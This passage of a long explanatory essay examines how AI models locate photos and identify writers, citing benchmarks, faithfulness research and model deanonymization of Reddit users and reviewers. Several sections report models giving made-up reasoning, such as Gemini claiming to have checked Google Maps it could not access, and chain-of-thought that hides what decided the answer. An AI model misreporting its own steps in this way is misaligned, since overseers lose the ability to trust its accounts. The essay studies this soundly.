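Goedecke's test of Piper's long prompt provides little evidence about whether longer thinking improves the guess. The long prompt was about ten times the length of the short one, but o3 thought for only about one second more on average.

The later models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had median errors almost twice as large as o3's, and Goedecke concluded that whatever made o3 good at this had not carried over. If the newer models are more intelligent, and more intelligent models can infer more from the same evidence, they should have done better.

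Lost visual knowledge is one possible explanation. OpenAI may have trained o3 on more location tasks, as Kang suspected, or given the later models fewer photos. But the details of the results leave room for others:

| Guesses out of 200 | o3 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 25 km | 58 | 26 | 39 |
| Within 100 km | 109 | 74 | 77 |
| Within 500 km | 176 | 148 | 161 |

The newer models lost much more accuracy at close range than at long range. GPT-5.4 made fewer than half as many guesses within 25 km as o3, but 84% as many within 500 km. Lower photo resolution could explain this pattern, because the model would lose small details such as signs and road markings. So could a shorter default thinking time, or training to avoid revealing people's exact locations. The cause of Claude Opus 4.8's failures to name authors is similarly unclear.

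Other tests of GPT-5, which came between o3 and these two models, give conflicting results on whether it was a step backwards. Bellingcat's trial of 24 models found GPT-5 "a considerable downgrade", even in its "Thinking" and "Pro" modes. But *Thinking with Map* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found it slightly better than o3 on one set of street photos from around the world, with 32.6% of guesses within 25 km, compared with 30.9% for o3. Bellingcat's mode names come from the ChatGPT app, while Ji and colleagues used the programming interface. Differences in how the two handle images and instructions could account for some of the conflict.

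Three fairly easy tests could separate these explanations. Giving GPT-5.5 enlarged crops of each photo would test whether it was missing details, and raising its effort setting would test whether it was thinking too briefly. Asking it to pick the true location out from several decoys would help show whether it still had the knowledge.

### Maps, searches and second attempts

Ji and colleagues measured how much a model gains from enlarging parts of a photo, as o3 did with Willison's, and from looking things up. They gave a small open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, one type of tool at a time and tested it on 2,500 recent street photos from China, each taken near a named place such as a shop:

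| Tool | Within 500 m | Within 25 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 28.0% | 60.1% |
| Zooming in | 1.5% | 26.5% | 53.6% |
| Web search | 1.8% | 29.3% | 49.7% |
| Maps | 16.2% | 28.1% | 44.6% |

Zooming in hardly helped, and it is the only one of these tools that adds nothing from outside the photo. Maps made a large difference at close range, because the model could read a shop's name and look up where the shop was. This lookup is a new observation of the kind the data processing inequality requires. The photos suited this method because the researchers had chosen ones taken near places that appear on the map.

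All three tools made the model worse at finding the right part of the world. Ji and colleagues attribute this to noise, such as search results for the wrong place, which can steer a model away from a good first guess. Training the model to use the tools on photos with known locations recovered most of the lost accuracy.

*Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities* (2025) also found that extra tools could help, reducing distance errors by up to 30.6% on Street View images. *Not Where You Think* (2026) has better evidence that organized thinking adds something beyond search. Its method, GeoTrace, makes a model extract clues and then work from large areas to small ones. On GPT-5-mini, this was better at finding the right street than plain prompting, with or without web search, but only competitive at broader levels.

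A model can also use more computation by making several attempts. Ji and colleagues had their trained model try each photo four times, and a second model chose the most convincing attempt. On the harder photos, this raised the share of guesses within 500 metres from 12.3% to 14.9%. The gain came from work done after the question arrived, although each attempt also made its own map searches.

Supplying knowledge with the question can also help. In *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models*, Yang and Deng (2026) turned expert GeoGuessr players' explanations into over a thousand short written rules. A larger model revised and extended these rules, and for each new photo the system picked up to seven that seemed relevant. This raised the share of guesses within 25 km from 10.9% to 16.5%, while randomly chosen rules raised it only to 11.8%.

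The model could evidently use the rules once it had them, so before that it either didn't know them or couldn't recall them at the right moment. This fits the argument that somebody has to have looked at the bollards. The size of the gain is less certain, because the starting rules seem to come from explanations of the same scenes used in the test.

### Comparing explanations with the experts'

A model usually gives reasons with its guess. This stated reasoning, written before or after the answer, may not be what produced the answer. If a model recognizes a Cambodian street and then writes about the angle of the shadows, it is describing a calculation that contributed nothing to its guess.

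Talreja and colleagues built GeoRC, the first test of these explanations against those of top GeoGuessr players. Three experts wrote 800 explanations for 500 scenes. All three explained the same 150 scenes and divided up the other 350. A language model then judged how well each point in one explanation matched the points in another. Precision is the average score for the points in the model's explanation, and recall is the average for the points in the expert's. The agreement score combines them:

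F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only when both measures are high, so a model cannot do well by listing every object in the scene or by making a single safe remark. The researchers also had a language model invent explanations from the country and city names alone.

| Source of the explanation | Agreement with experts | Right country |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 56.7 | 90.0–97.3% |
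| GPT-4.1 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.1 | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 24.0 | 58.4% |
| Invented without the picture | 18.1 | Told the answer |

Among the four strongest models, the ones that gave better explanations did not guess better. GPT-4.1 agreed most with the experts but named the fewest countries correctly. Llama's explanations were only slightly closer to the experts' than explanations written without the picture. Yet it named the right country for 58% of the scenes, too many to be chance, so it must have used much more of the picture than its explanations conveyed.

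The comparison with invented explanations puts the small models at a disadvantage, though, because the inventor knew the true location and could mention features common there. Llama got the country wrong in two cases out of five, and an explanation for the wrong country will rarely match an expert's. Its score might be much higher on the scenes it got right.

The experts' own score of 57 is also a reason not to treat their explanations as the one correct answer. They were all very good at the game, yet they mentioned different things. An explanation lists only what its writer found worth mentioning, and two people can identify the same country from different evidence. Models may do so too. A model that relies on colours and textures, as im2gps did, may be unable to put them into words. Piper suspects that Claude recognizes her writing from tics too subtle for it to describe.

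Some of the stated reasons were false, which different cues cannot explain. Talreja and colleagues found that models described buildings and road signs that were not in the picture, and treated a bollard as proof that a scene in Czechia was in Germany. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one scene in Ukraine. It wrote that blurred letters on a bus stop suggested a particular town and that it had confirmed the exact spot on Google Maps. It had no access to Google Maps, so at least that step did not contribute to the answer.

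Readers can easily believe that a model took such steps. Di Gisi and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as checking its clues for a Copenhagen street against maps and Street View, although nothing in their published set-up gave it access to either.

The models also missed small details that the experts used, such as snow poles far down a Norwegian road. EarthWhere offers some evidence that missing such details affects the guesses as well as the explanations. When Qian and colleagues added one to three clues from people's explanations to the question, most models scored higher, so at least some of the clues that people mention also help models when someone points them out.

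### Reasons made up afterwards

Piper found that the models' justifications for naming her were often "absolute nonsense". Claude supported its guess about her film review by writing that effective altruists, whose movement she has often written about, famously love *To Be or Not to Be*, which she doubts. ChatGPT wrote that her college application essay was clearly by someone who would go on to explain complex policy ideas for a living. That explanation seems to work backwards from Piper's later career to the essay.

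Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it describes what led to the answer. To test this, they need to change something and see whether the explanation reflects the change. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern.

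Newer reasoning models write much longer chains of thought before they answer, but these can still leave out what decided the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that gave an answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, though both models have since been replaced.

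The same problem occurs with pictures. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) cites research showing that a model can answer a question about an image correctly without needing the image, while its reasoning reads as if it relied on it. To address this, the paper makes the model give coordinates for each object it mentions, so that someone can check whether the object is there. This would catch an imaginary road sign but would not show whether a real one had influenced the answer.

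EarthWhere's measure of reasoning has a similar weakness. Qian and colleagues scored how many of the human clues each model used, giving more weight to clues that narrowed the location down further. For o3 at high effort, this score had a correlation of 0.22 with the answer score, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. For GPT-5 the correlation was 0.13, but users see only a summary of GPT-5's thinking, so its clue score may be a poor measure of how it reasons.

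Written reasoning can affect a model's answer even though some explanations are unfaithful. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short and made it answer at once. This often changed the answer on algebra problems but hardly ever on easy science questions. A model multiplying two long numbers needs to write down the intermediate results, as a person does. The software that GPT-6 Astra wrote for the Enigma message certainly helped it find the key. If extra thinking barely changes how well a model locates photos, locating most photos is probably more like answering the easy science questions.

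### Steps inside the network

A model that answers well without written reasoning has not necessarily memorized the answer, as Anthropic's research on what happens inside Claude shows. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it immediately answered "Austin." It could have remembered the two cities together, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

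The researchers traced which internal features, or patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable ideas, contributed to the answer. They found that features for Texas became active between Dallas and Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, without changing the question, Claude answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affected the answer, although Claude had not written it down. The researchers also found a weaker direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so both explanations were partly right.

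In the same study, Claude gave an unfaithful explanation of simple arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, it used one path to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit, then combined the results to get 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, an explanation it had learned separately from the way it adds.

A model that locates a photo in one pass could combine a bollard found in several countries with a road marking found in only a few of them. This supports the view that greater intelligence draws more from the same evidence, because some of the reasoning may happen within that pass, where an effort setting cannot increase it. But in training, the model learned both the facts and how to combine them. A single pass also allows only a limited number of steps, so the model has to continue longer chains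 of reasoning in writing.

No published study seems to have traced a photo guess in this way, but a simpler test does not require access to the inside of the model. Someone could ask a model for its reasons, hide the features it mentions behind grey boxes like those in the PlaNet test, and ask again in a new conversation. If the model cites the snow poles as a reason for guessing Norway and becomes much less confident without them, the poles probably mattered. If it is just as confident, the result is harder to interpret, since the mountains alone may have been enough. Repeating the test with equally large areas that the model did not mention would show whether its stated reasons predict what it relies on better than chance.

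## Whether accuracy follows the amount of training data

If a model's answers come from training data, it should do worse on writers who publish little and on places that few people photograph, even when the text or photo offers just as many clues. But cases with equal clues are hard to find. A model may identify a famous novelist more easily than an unknown one because its training data includes more of her work, or because her style is more distinctive.

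### Writers who publish little

Claude had identified Piper as the author of several unpublished drafts. She also tried passages by friends who publish little under their real names, and the models identified none of them. One close friend has no public social media accounts, so Piper used messages from a group chat. Claude guessed Piper and another chat member with an internet presence, both close friends of the real author. Given more passages, it guessed other mutual friends, and it attributed a second friend's writing to yet another friend. One reader suggested that Claude guesses Piper because she often runs this test, which could explain why it named her but not why it named the others.

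Piper thinks friends pick up one another's habits of style. If so, Claude had most of the information it needed to identify the writer. If 20 people share a style, narrowing eight billion people down to those 20 takes about 28.6 of the 33 bits needed to pick out one person. The last 4.3 bits have to come from differences between the friends, and Claude can use those differences only for friends whose writing was in its training data.

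The training data also has to include the right kind of writing. Another prolific blogger found that three models could identify the blogger from new paragraphs but not from four college application drafts written in 2003. Their training data probably included plenty of the blogger's adult writing and very little from before. But a writer doesn't need to be famous. Claude responds to Stevens, the minor blogger who described a jiu-jitsu move, that it does not know who he is, and then names him from his writing.

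Desai and colleagues, who ran the test on anonymous peer reviews, also collected recent Reddit comments and fiction and sorted the writers by how visible they were.

| Writers | Texts for which Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer |
|---|---|
| Reddit users with no activity in that forum in the past year | 2% |
| Reddit users with 1–50 posts there | 13% |
| Reddit users with more than 500 posts there | 69% |
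| Fiction writers with no Goodreads profile | 4% |
| Fiction writers with 1,000–10,000 ratings | 50% |
| Fiction writers with over a million ratings | 100% (15 stories) |

Accuracy also varied with the subject of the forum. Fable named the writers of 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on programming forums.

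The training view predicts this pattern, but nobody controlled how much of each writer's work was in the training data. Heavy users of a forum may have more recognizable interests. Fable also did better with longer texts, naming the writers of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. If well-known writers tend to publish longer stories, some of their advantage comes from length.

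The closest thing to a controlled comparison uses text written by AI models. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces from the same sets of prompts, then asked other models who had written each text. Fable named the right company for nearly every text by an OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. It also named the exact model for 64% of the texts by three models from before mid-2025, whose writing had had time to spread across the web. For models released in 2026, it named the exact model for one text out of 1,792. It usually chose an older model from the same company instead, much as Claude had picked better-known members of Piper's circle. Newer models may write more alike, but the prompts were the same and the drop is very large.

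Every model tested in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) was also more accurate at attributing quotations to better-known authors, as measured by Google hits, and the relationship was strongest for the best models. If better reasoning made up for thin data, the relationship might have been weakest for those models. But the quotations themselves may have been in the training data, and a weak model that gets few answers right has less room to show a difference between authors.

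### Places that few people photograph

In the EarthWhere test, models without web search averaged 61.2% when naming places in photos from YouTube videos, which mostly show Europe and America, and 18.5% on the mainly Chinese photos from Bilibili. Qian and colleagues attribute the gap to regional bias. The gap is 42.7 percentage points, although they describe the YouTube score as 42.7% higher.

Different people chose the two sets of photos, and the Bilibili ones may just be harder. Chinese developers presumably use more Chinese training material, but their models also scored lower on the Bilibili photos. GLM-4.5V scored 56.8% on the YouTube photos and 19.6% on the Bilibili ones, and Skywork-R1V3 scored 33.2% and 13.4%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat both of them on the Bilibili photos, with 26.1%. So difficulty probably explains a good part of the gap. However, Skywork was the only model that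 placed a larger share of the Bilibili photos (53%) than of the YouTube photos (44%) within 200 km, as one would expect if its training data covered China relatively well.

Readers of Alexander's blog also reported failures, which he collected in *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. One gave o3 a photo from Kyrgyzstan with plenty of rock and vegetation to analyse, and o3 guessed Colorado. On a second try it thought for seven minutes and suggested Australia, Europe, New Zealand and Argentina, but nowhere in Central Asia. The reader guessed that the training data might contain a hundred times as many pictures of Colorado as of Kyrgyz mountains. Another reader found that o3 misplaced streets in Siberia by thousands of kilometres and did not always recognize Russia without Russian writing or a flag.

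A region's total number of photos cannot be the whole explanation, because o3 also failed in the United States. A third reader tried ten photos, and o3 placed central Illinois in Japan and Buffalo, New York, in South Wales. It did much better at tourist sites, identifying the exact resort in Costa Rica after a follow-up question. Alexander thought "good at tourist spots" was the best rule of thumb he had seen. He then tried two of his own vague mountain pictures, and o3 recognized Mount Fuji but not Mount Olympus. People photograph tourist sites often, but they also go there because the places look unusual, so either the number of photos or the unusual appearance could explain the rule.

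Street View allows fairer comparisons because all the pictures come from the same source. In *GeoAgent*, Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,200 scenes from 100 cities, grouped by annual visitors. When the models saw four views of each scene, GPT-5 Mini's average accuracy was 76% in the most visited cities and 56% in the least visited. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the figures were 72% and 47%. Poor image quality is an unlikely cause, at least for differences between rich and poor regions, because the pictures from developing regions were slightly newer and just as sharp. However, visitor numbers are a rough substitute for photo counts. The least visited group includes Siem Reap, the base for visiting Angkor's temples, which must be among the most photographed places in Asia.

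Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters*, found the same kind of gap in models from 2024, which averaged 52.4% city accuracy in cities of more than ten million people and 38.5% in smaller ones. Wrong guesses often named a large city in the same country. GPT-4o answered "Lagos" 44% of the time for Nigerian images, although only a tenth of them came from there, and it never named the cities of Nnewi or Uyo. For Brazil, 60% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were São Paulo.

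Guessing Lagos can be sensible. If photos from Lagos are ten times as common as photos from Uyo, Uyo is the better guess only when the picture is more than ten times as likely to occur among Uyo photos as among Lagos photos. GPT-4o's guesses evidently reflected which Nigerian city people photograph most, but often not how the other cities differ from it. Huang and colleagues used equal numbers of images from each city, so favoring Lagos lowered the model's accuracy.

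### Counting the training photos

No published study seems to have compared a leading model's errors for each region with the number of photos of that region in its training data. The companies keep that data private, so the evidence is fragmentary.

*Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) examined English captions of common things, such as houses and flags, in three widely used public datasets. Among captions that revealed a country, 48.0% came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, 3.8% from Africa and 1.8% from South America. South America's share was much higher, at 26.4%, in the Spanish captions of one dataset.

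Another piece is how accuracy grows with the number of examples. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), image models of the CLIP type roughly followed

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

where n is how often a concept appears in the training data, and a and b are constants. Going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 therefore helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. If the same rule held for places, and the reader's hundredfold guess were right, Colorado would be ahead of Kyrgyzstan by 2b. But these models were sorting pictures into categories or matching them to captions, and they are now old.

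Programs built specifically to locate photos show the link more directly. *GT-Loc* (2025) reports that errors tend to be larger where fewer people live. *Scaling Image Geo-Localization to Continent Level* (2025) describes a way to compensate for sparse training photos. One version of its system relied on information stored from the training photos of each area, and did best where those photos were dense. Adding aerial images greatly improved results in rural areas with few photos. The system still needed an image of each place, but it could be an aerial one, because the system had learned in general how ground and aerial views correspond.

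The number of photos also matters less when nothing indicates where they were taken. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a simple formula could recover latitude and longitude from the numbers inside various networks. A model with about 600 million parameters trained on images and captions did better than one with seven billion trained on images alone, although both used the same dataset. A million unlabelled photos of Kyrgyz valleys might therefore help less than a much smaller number whose captions name the valley.

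### Remembering the photo or knowing the place

A model could do well on heavily photographed places because it remembers particular photos, or because it has learned what such places look like. Testing it on unpublished photos rules out memory of the same photo, but not of others taken at the same spot. Thousands of hikers have photographed Kala Pattar, and some of the rocks in Alexander's picture may appear in theirs.

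Flipping the pictures, as Alexander did, may not prevent a match either. Developers often train image networks on flipped copies so that the networks learn to ignore the difference, so a model may recognize a mirrored mountain almost as easily as the original. Flipping also reverses writing, the side of the road cars drive on and the direction of shadows. A correct guess from a flipped street scene suggests that the model either corrected for these changes or relied on other cues.

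*AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), a study of South Korea, compared models' accuracy on Street View images with their accuracy on 270 new photos taken for the study. Some models placed a smaller share of the new photos within 1 km of the correct location. Gemini had the largest drop, which might mean that it had already seen some of the Street View images. But most models did better on the new photos at 100 metres and at 20 km, probably because the pictures were clearer and their text was easier to read. If the models had got most of their right answers by remembering individual images, accuracy should have fallen at every distance. Some small models beat larger ones at 20 km because they guessed Seoul so often.

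With writing, it is easier to rule out memory of the item itself. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch, each on one author's works. Each model predicted unseen passages by that author better than passages by anyone else. The method worked for eight authors and supported the view that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book, which first appeared under L. Frank Baum's name. Because the researchers chose all the training text, the experiment shows that exposure to an author's work is enough for a model to learn regularities that carry over to new text.

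Style is only one of those regularities. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords describing a recent research paper and asked for two people who work on the topic. For 12% of the 34 papers tested, at least one of the two was an author. This rose to 53% when Opus had the title and abstract. When it saw the full text and had to name the author, it succeeded for 76%. Much of the skill at attributing research papers therefore comes from knowing who works on what. Disguising the style also left some of the skill intact. Accuracy on a set of private peer reviews fell from about 41% to 15% after Gemini 4 Argon reworded them.

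### Which documents an answer depends on

Researchers can also start from an answer and look for the training documents behind it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The direct method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see how the answer changes. That is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents, so they estimated the effect with a formula:

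influence = −aᵀ H⁻¹ d

Here d describes how the model's error on the document changes as each parameter changes, and a describes how the log-probability of the answer changes. H describes how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the parameters. A positive result means giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more probable. To check the method on a smaller scale, the researchers retrained a model without the documents the method ranked as most influential. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

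They ranked five million documents for 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones. Then they searched the 500 most influential documents for each answer:

| | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual answer among the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical answer among the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

For the mathematical questions, the influential documents tended to show how to do the calculation. For all 20 questions about the slope of a line between two points, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or a formula for slopes. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers were different. The answers to many individual steps appeared elsewhere in the five million documents, but they had little influence.

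Two models had therefore learned a procedure they could apply to new numbers, which is more than looking up an answer. But the procedure also came from training documents. The models were small and the mathematics was easy. Five million documents are also a tiny sample of the training data, so Ruis and colleagues could not rule out more influential documents outside that sample.

Nobody seems to have traced a photo guess or an authorship guess in this way. Linking a style to a name looks more like the factual questions, because no general procedure leads from a way of using commas to "Kelsey Piper". Working out latitude from a shadow is more like finding a slope. Most photo guesses probably involve both, since facts about utility poles and plants supply the likelihood ratios and a general method combines them.

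### Changing the rules of a familiar task

A model that has learned a procedure should be able to adapt when a rule changes. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks, including arithmetic, chess and programming. In base nine, for example, 25 + 16 is 42 instead of 41. The method is the one children learn at school, except that a column carries over at nine instead of ten.

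GPT-4 and the other models did much worse under the altered rules, even though separate checks showed they generally understood what had changed. They still did better than chance on most tasks, so they were not purely reciting. They did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. This suggests that even skill at a procedure can depend on how often that version of it appeared in the training data.

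These models are long out of date, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the whole set of tests on the strongest models of 2026. A smaller test in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used questions whose premises contradict known facts. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary questions and 41.2% on the altered ones, and a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Their written reasoning often went back to the familiar fact. Models this small are a poor guide to what the best ones can do. GPT-6 Astra wrote a working simulation of an Enigma machine to break the 1941 message, so it can follow unusual rules when it can turn them into a program.

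### When the model has the knowledge and still fails

A fall in accuracy where training data are thin shows that a model needs knowledge, but not that knowledge is enough. Neither a lookup table nor a brilliant reasoner could name Piper's friend without having come across her name. Testing whether knowledge is enough requires cases where the model has it.

Desai and colleagues came close to doing this by asking models how well they knew each writer, giving only the name or username. The ratings predicted success better than posting activity did. Suppose one picks at random a Reddit account that Opus 5.5 could identify and one that it could not. The first had the higher familiarity rating 89% of the time (counting ties as half), and the higher level of activity 78% of the time. For 565 accounts, they also reported how familiarity and success went together:

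| | Opus identified the user | Opus did not |
|---|---|---|
| Opus rated the account familiar | 166 | 219 |
| Opus did not rate it familiar | 31 | 149 |

Opus failed to identify more than half of the accounts it rated as familiar. It may have lacked the skill to connect the comments with what it knew, or it may have known the username but little of the user's writing. Like Claude with Stevens, Opus may also have learned more about the users of the 31 accounts in the bottom row than it could report when asked, so its success with them may have depended on that knowledge.

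Comparing models on the same texts gives another hint. On the anonymous peer reviews, Fable named 55% of the reviewers, Gemini 4 Argon 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%. Every company could have trained on those reviewers' published papers, but outsiders don't know what each model was trained on, so differences in training data could still explain much of the gap.

Changing only the reasoning effort avoids that problem, because the model's training stays the same. On Reddit accounts that Fable rated as very familiar, it named about 90% of the writers at every effort setting. On 19 accounts that it rated as only a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, with most of the gain at the highest setting. Opus and Argon also improved most on slightly familiar accounts. On accounts that Fable rated as unfamiliar, it named 8% of the writers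 at the highest setting and none at lower settings.

Thinking longer can therefore make up for some missing training data, at least for writers the model has already encountered in training. Desai and colleagues compare this to questions about rare facts, where thinking helps a model recall something it has stored only weakly. Similarly, a person might recall an old classmate's name by going through the seating plan, but only if the name is still somewhere in memory.

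## Whether models can find regularities their training did not contain

Fable could name some Reddit users only after long reasoning, but their comments were presumably in its training data. Finding a pattern that nobody had recorded before training ended is a harder test, and what reasoning can achieve depends on the kind of pattern.

A mathematical truth follows from axioms and definitions that people have already written down. Finding it may take centuries, but it doesn't require observing the world. An empirical regularity, such as the second car that appears behind the Street View camera in Nigeria, could have been different, so a reasoner can learn it only if some observation contains evidence of it.

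The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids flow, raise both kinds of question. One is a famous problem about whether the equations always have well-behaved solutions, and its answer follows from the equations. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 and formulated it fully in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The other question is whether water obeys the equations, which people answered by measuring water.

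The data processing inequality from the discussion of ciphers applies to both mathematical and empirical questions. The training data already includes the axioms of mathematics, so if they settle a question, the model only needs to compute the answer. For an empirical question, the model may also need facts that its training data doesn't contain.

Two predictions by the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier illustrate this difference. In 1846 he used oddities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune within a degree of it. He later used the same kind of reasoning on Mercury and proposed another planet close to the Sun, but that planet does not exist. Mercury's orbit is odd because Newton's law is slightly wrong, which he could not have discovered by applying the law more carefully.

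### Proofs that nobody had written

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps built from polynomials. Take the map that sends the point (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches areas near a point, comes from the slopes of the two formulas:

1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1

The determinant is constant, and the map's inverse, (x − y², y), is also a polynomial map. The conjecture was that every polynomial map with a nonzero constant determinant has a polynomial inverse.

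In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He had found it with Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Monash Lens used his casual post on X as its headline, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the counterexample with a second proof checker, Isabelle.

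To check such a counterexample, one calculates the determinant and then finds two different points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that the map has no inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, on his blog What's new, that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Three polynomials of degree five in three variables have 168 coefficients between them. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10⁸⁰ maps to try.

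In November Alpöge released a proof, also found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In remarks that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month, Alpöge said he guided the approach until Claude far outpaced him near the end.

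These results rule out the cruder forms of the view that training supplies the answer. The training data contained many decades of failed attempts on both problems but no solution to either, so a model that only reproduced what people had written could not have solved them. Training presumably supplied most of the techniques, but the solutions combined them in ways that no mathematician had managed.

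Results from mathematics and games are much weaker evidence that a model can do without observation, because neither field requires observing the world. A mathematician who wants more data on prime numbers can calculate more primes, and AlphaZero could play another game against itself. Lean, a proof checker, also catches every invalid step in a proof automatically. A model reasoning about a rival's plans or road paint in Panama can't generate the facts it lacks or run a program that rejects its wrong guesses.

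### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

The laws of physics fall between these cases, since the evidence for them is empirical but much of it may already be in the data. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to moons, tides and cannonballs. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a neural network that can predict planets' positions, as Kepler could, also arrives at Newton's law of gravity.

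They simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. It became extremely good at this. On solar systems it had not seen, its R² was above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

The researchers then gave the network a small number of true forces and trained it a little further to predict the rest. Someone who had understood gravity would need very few examples. The network received 1% of the forces in our own solar system and predicted the others badly. On a larger set of 10,000 systems, the researchers had a program search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. Newton's law is

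F ∝ m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses and positions led to Newton's law all five times.

An orbit alone does not determine the force on a planet, because the force depends on the planet's mass, which cancels out of its motion. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the extra training. After that, only the distance changed within a system, and halving it should have quadrupled the force.

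Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest what went wrong. Networks that had learned to predict moves almost always chose legal ones. When the researchers trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, yet the legal moves on its mistaken board were frequently the same as on the real one. Training had rewarded correct predictions, and the network had kept about as much information about the board as it needed to make them, just as a network trained only to continue an orbit can do so without learning the force behind it.

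Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary label, so the network had to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned this only partly. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the true coordinates from what the network had learned about the labels, they got an R² of 0.86, which is too rough to calculate distances, let alone their squares.

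They therefore trained new networks on plain coordinates, with some noise added to keep small errors from building up. A network given the last 100 positions learned Kepler's version. The researchers could read the shape of the ellipse from its internal activity with an R² of 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. For a network given just the last two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

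So a general-purpose network can represent the force, which weakens the more pessimistic readings of the orbit study. But it needed a lot of help. For short time steps Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network given only two positions has everything in this formula except the acceleration, so it must compute something close to the force to predict well. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law has this form, and, as they acknowledge, they looked for the force inside the network because they knew it should be there. The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, so nothing in the training would have favoured Newton's law without the researchers' choices.

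Models that have certainly met Newton's law in training can fail to apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments, together with the force at ten of them, and asked for the other values without mentioning that they were forces. Most of the answers were poor. In the published example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) near the start, where the force is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵, and at (−20.28, −15.66) at the end. The squared distances from the sun are 728.3 and 656.5, so Newton's law gives a final force of

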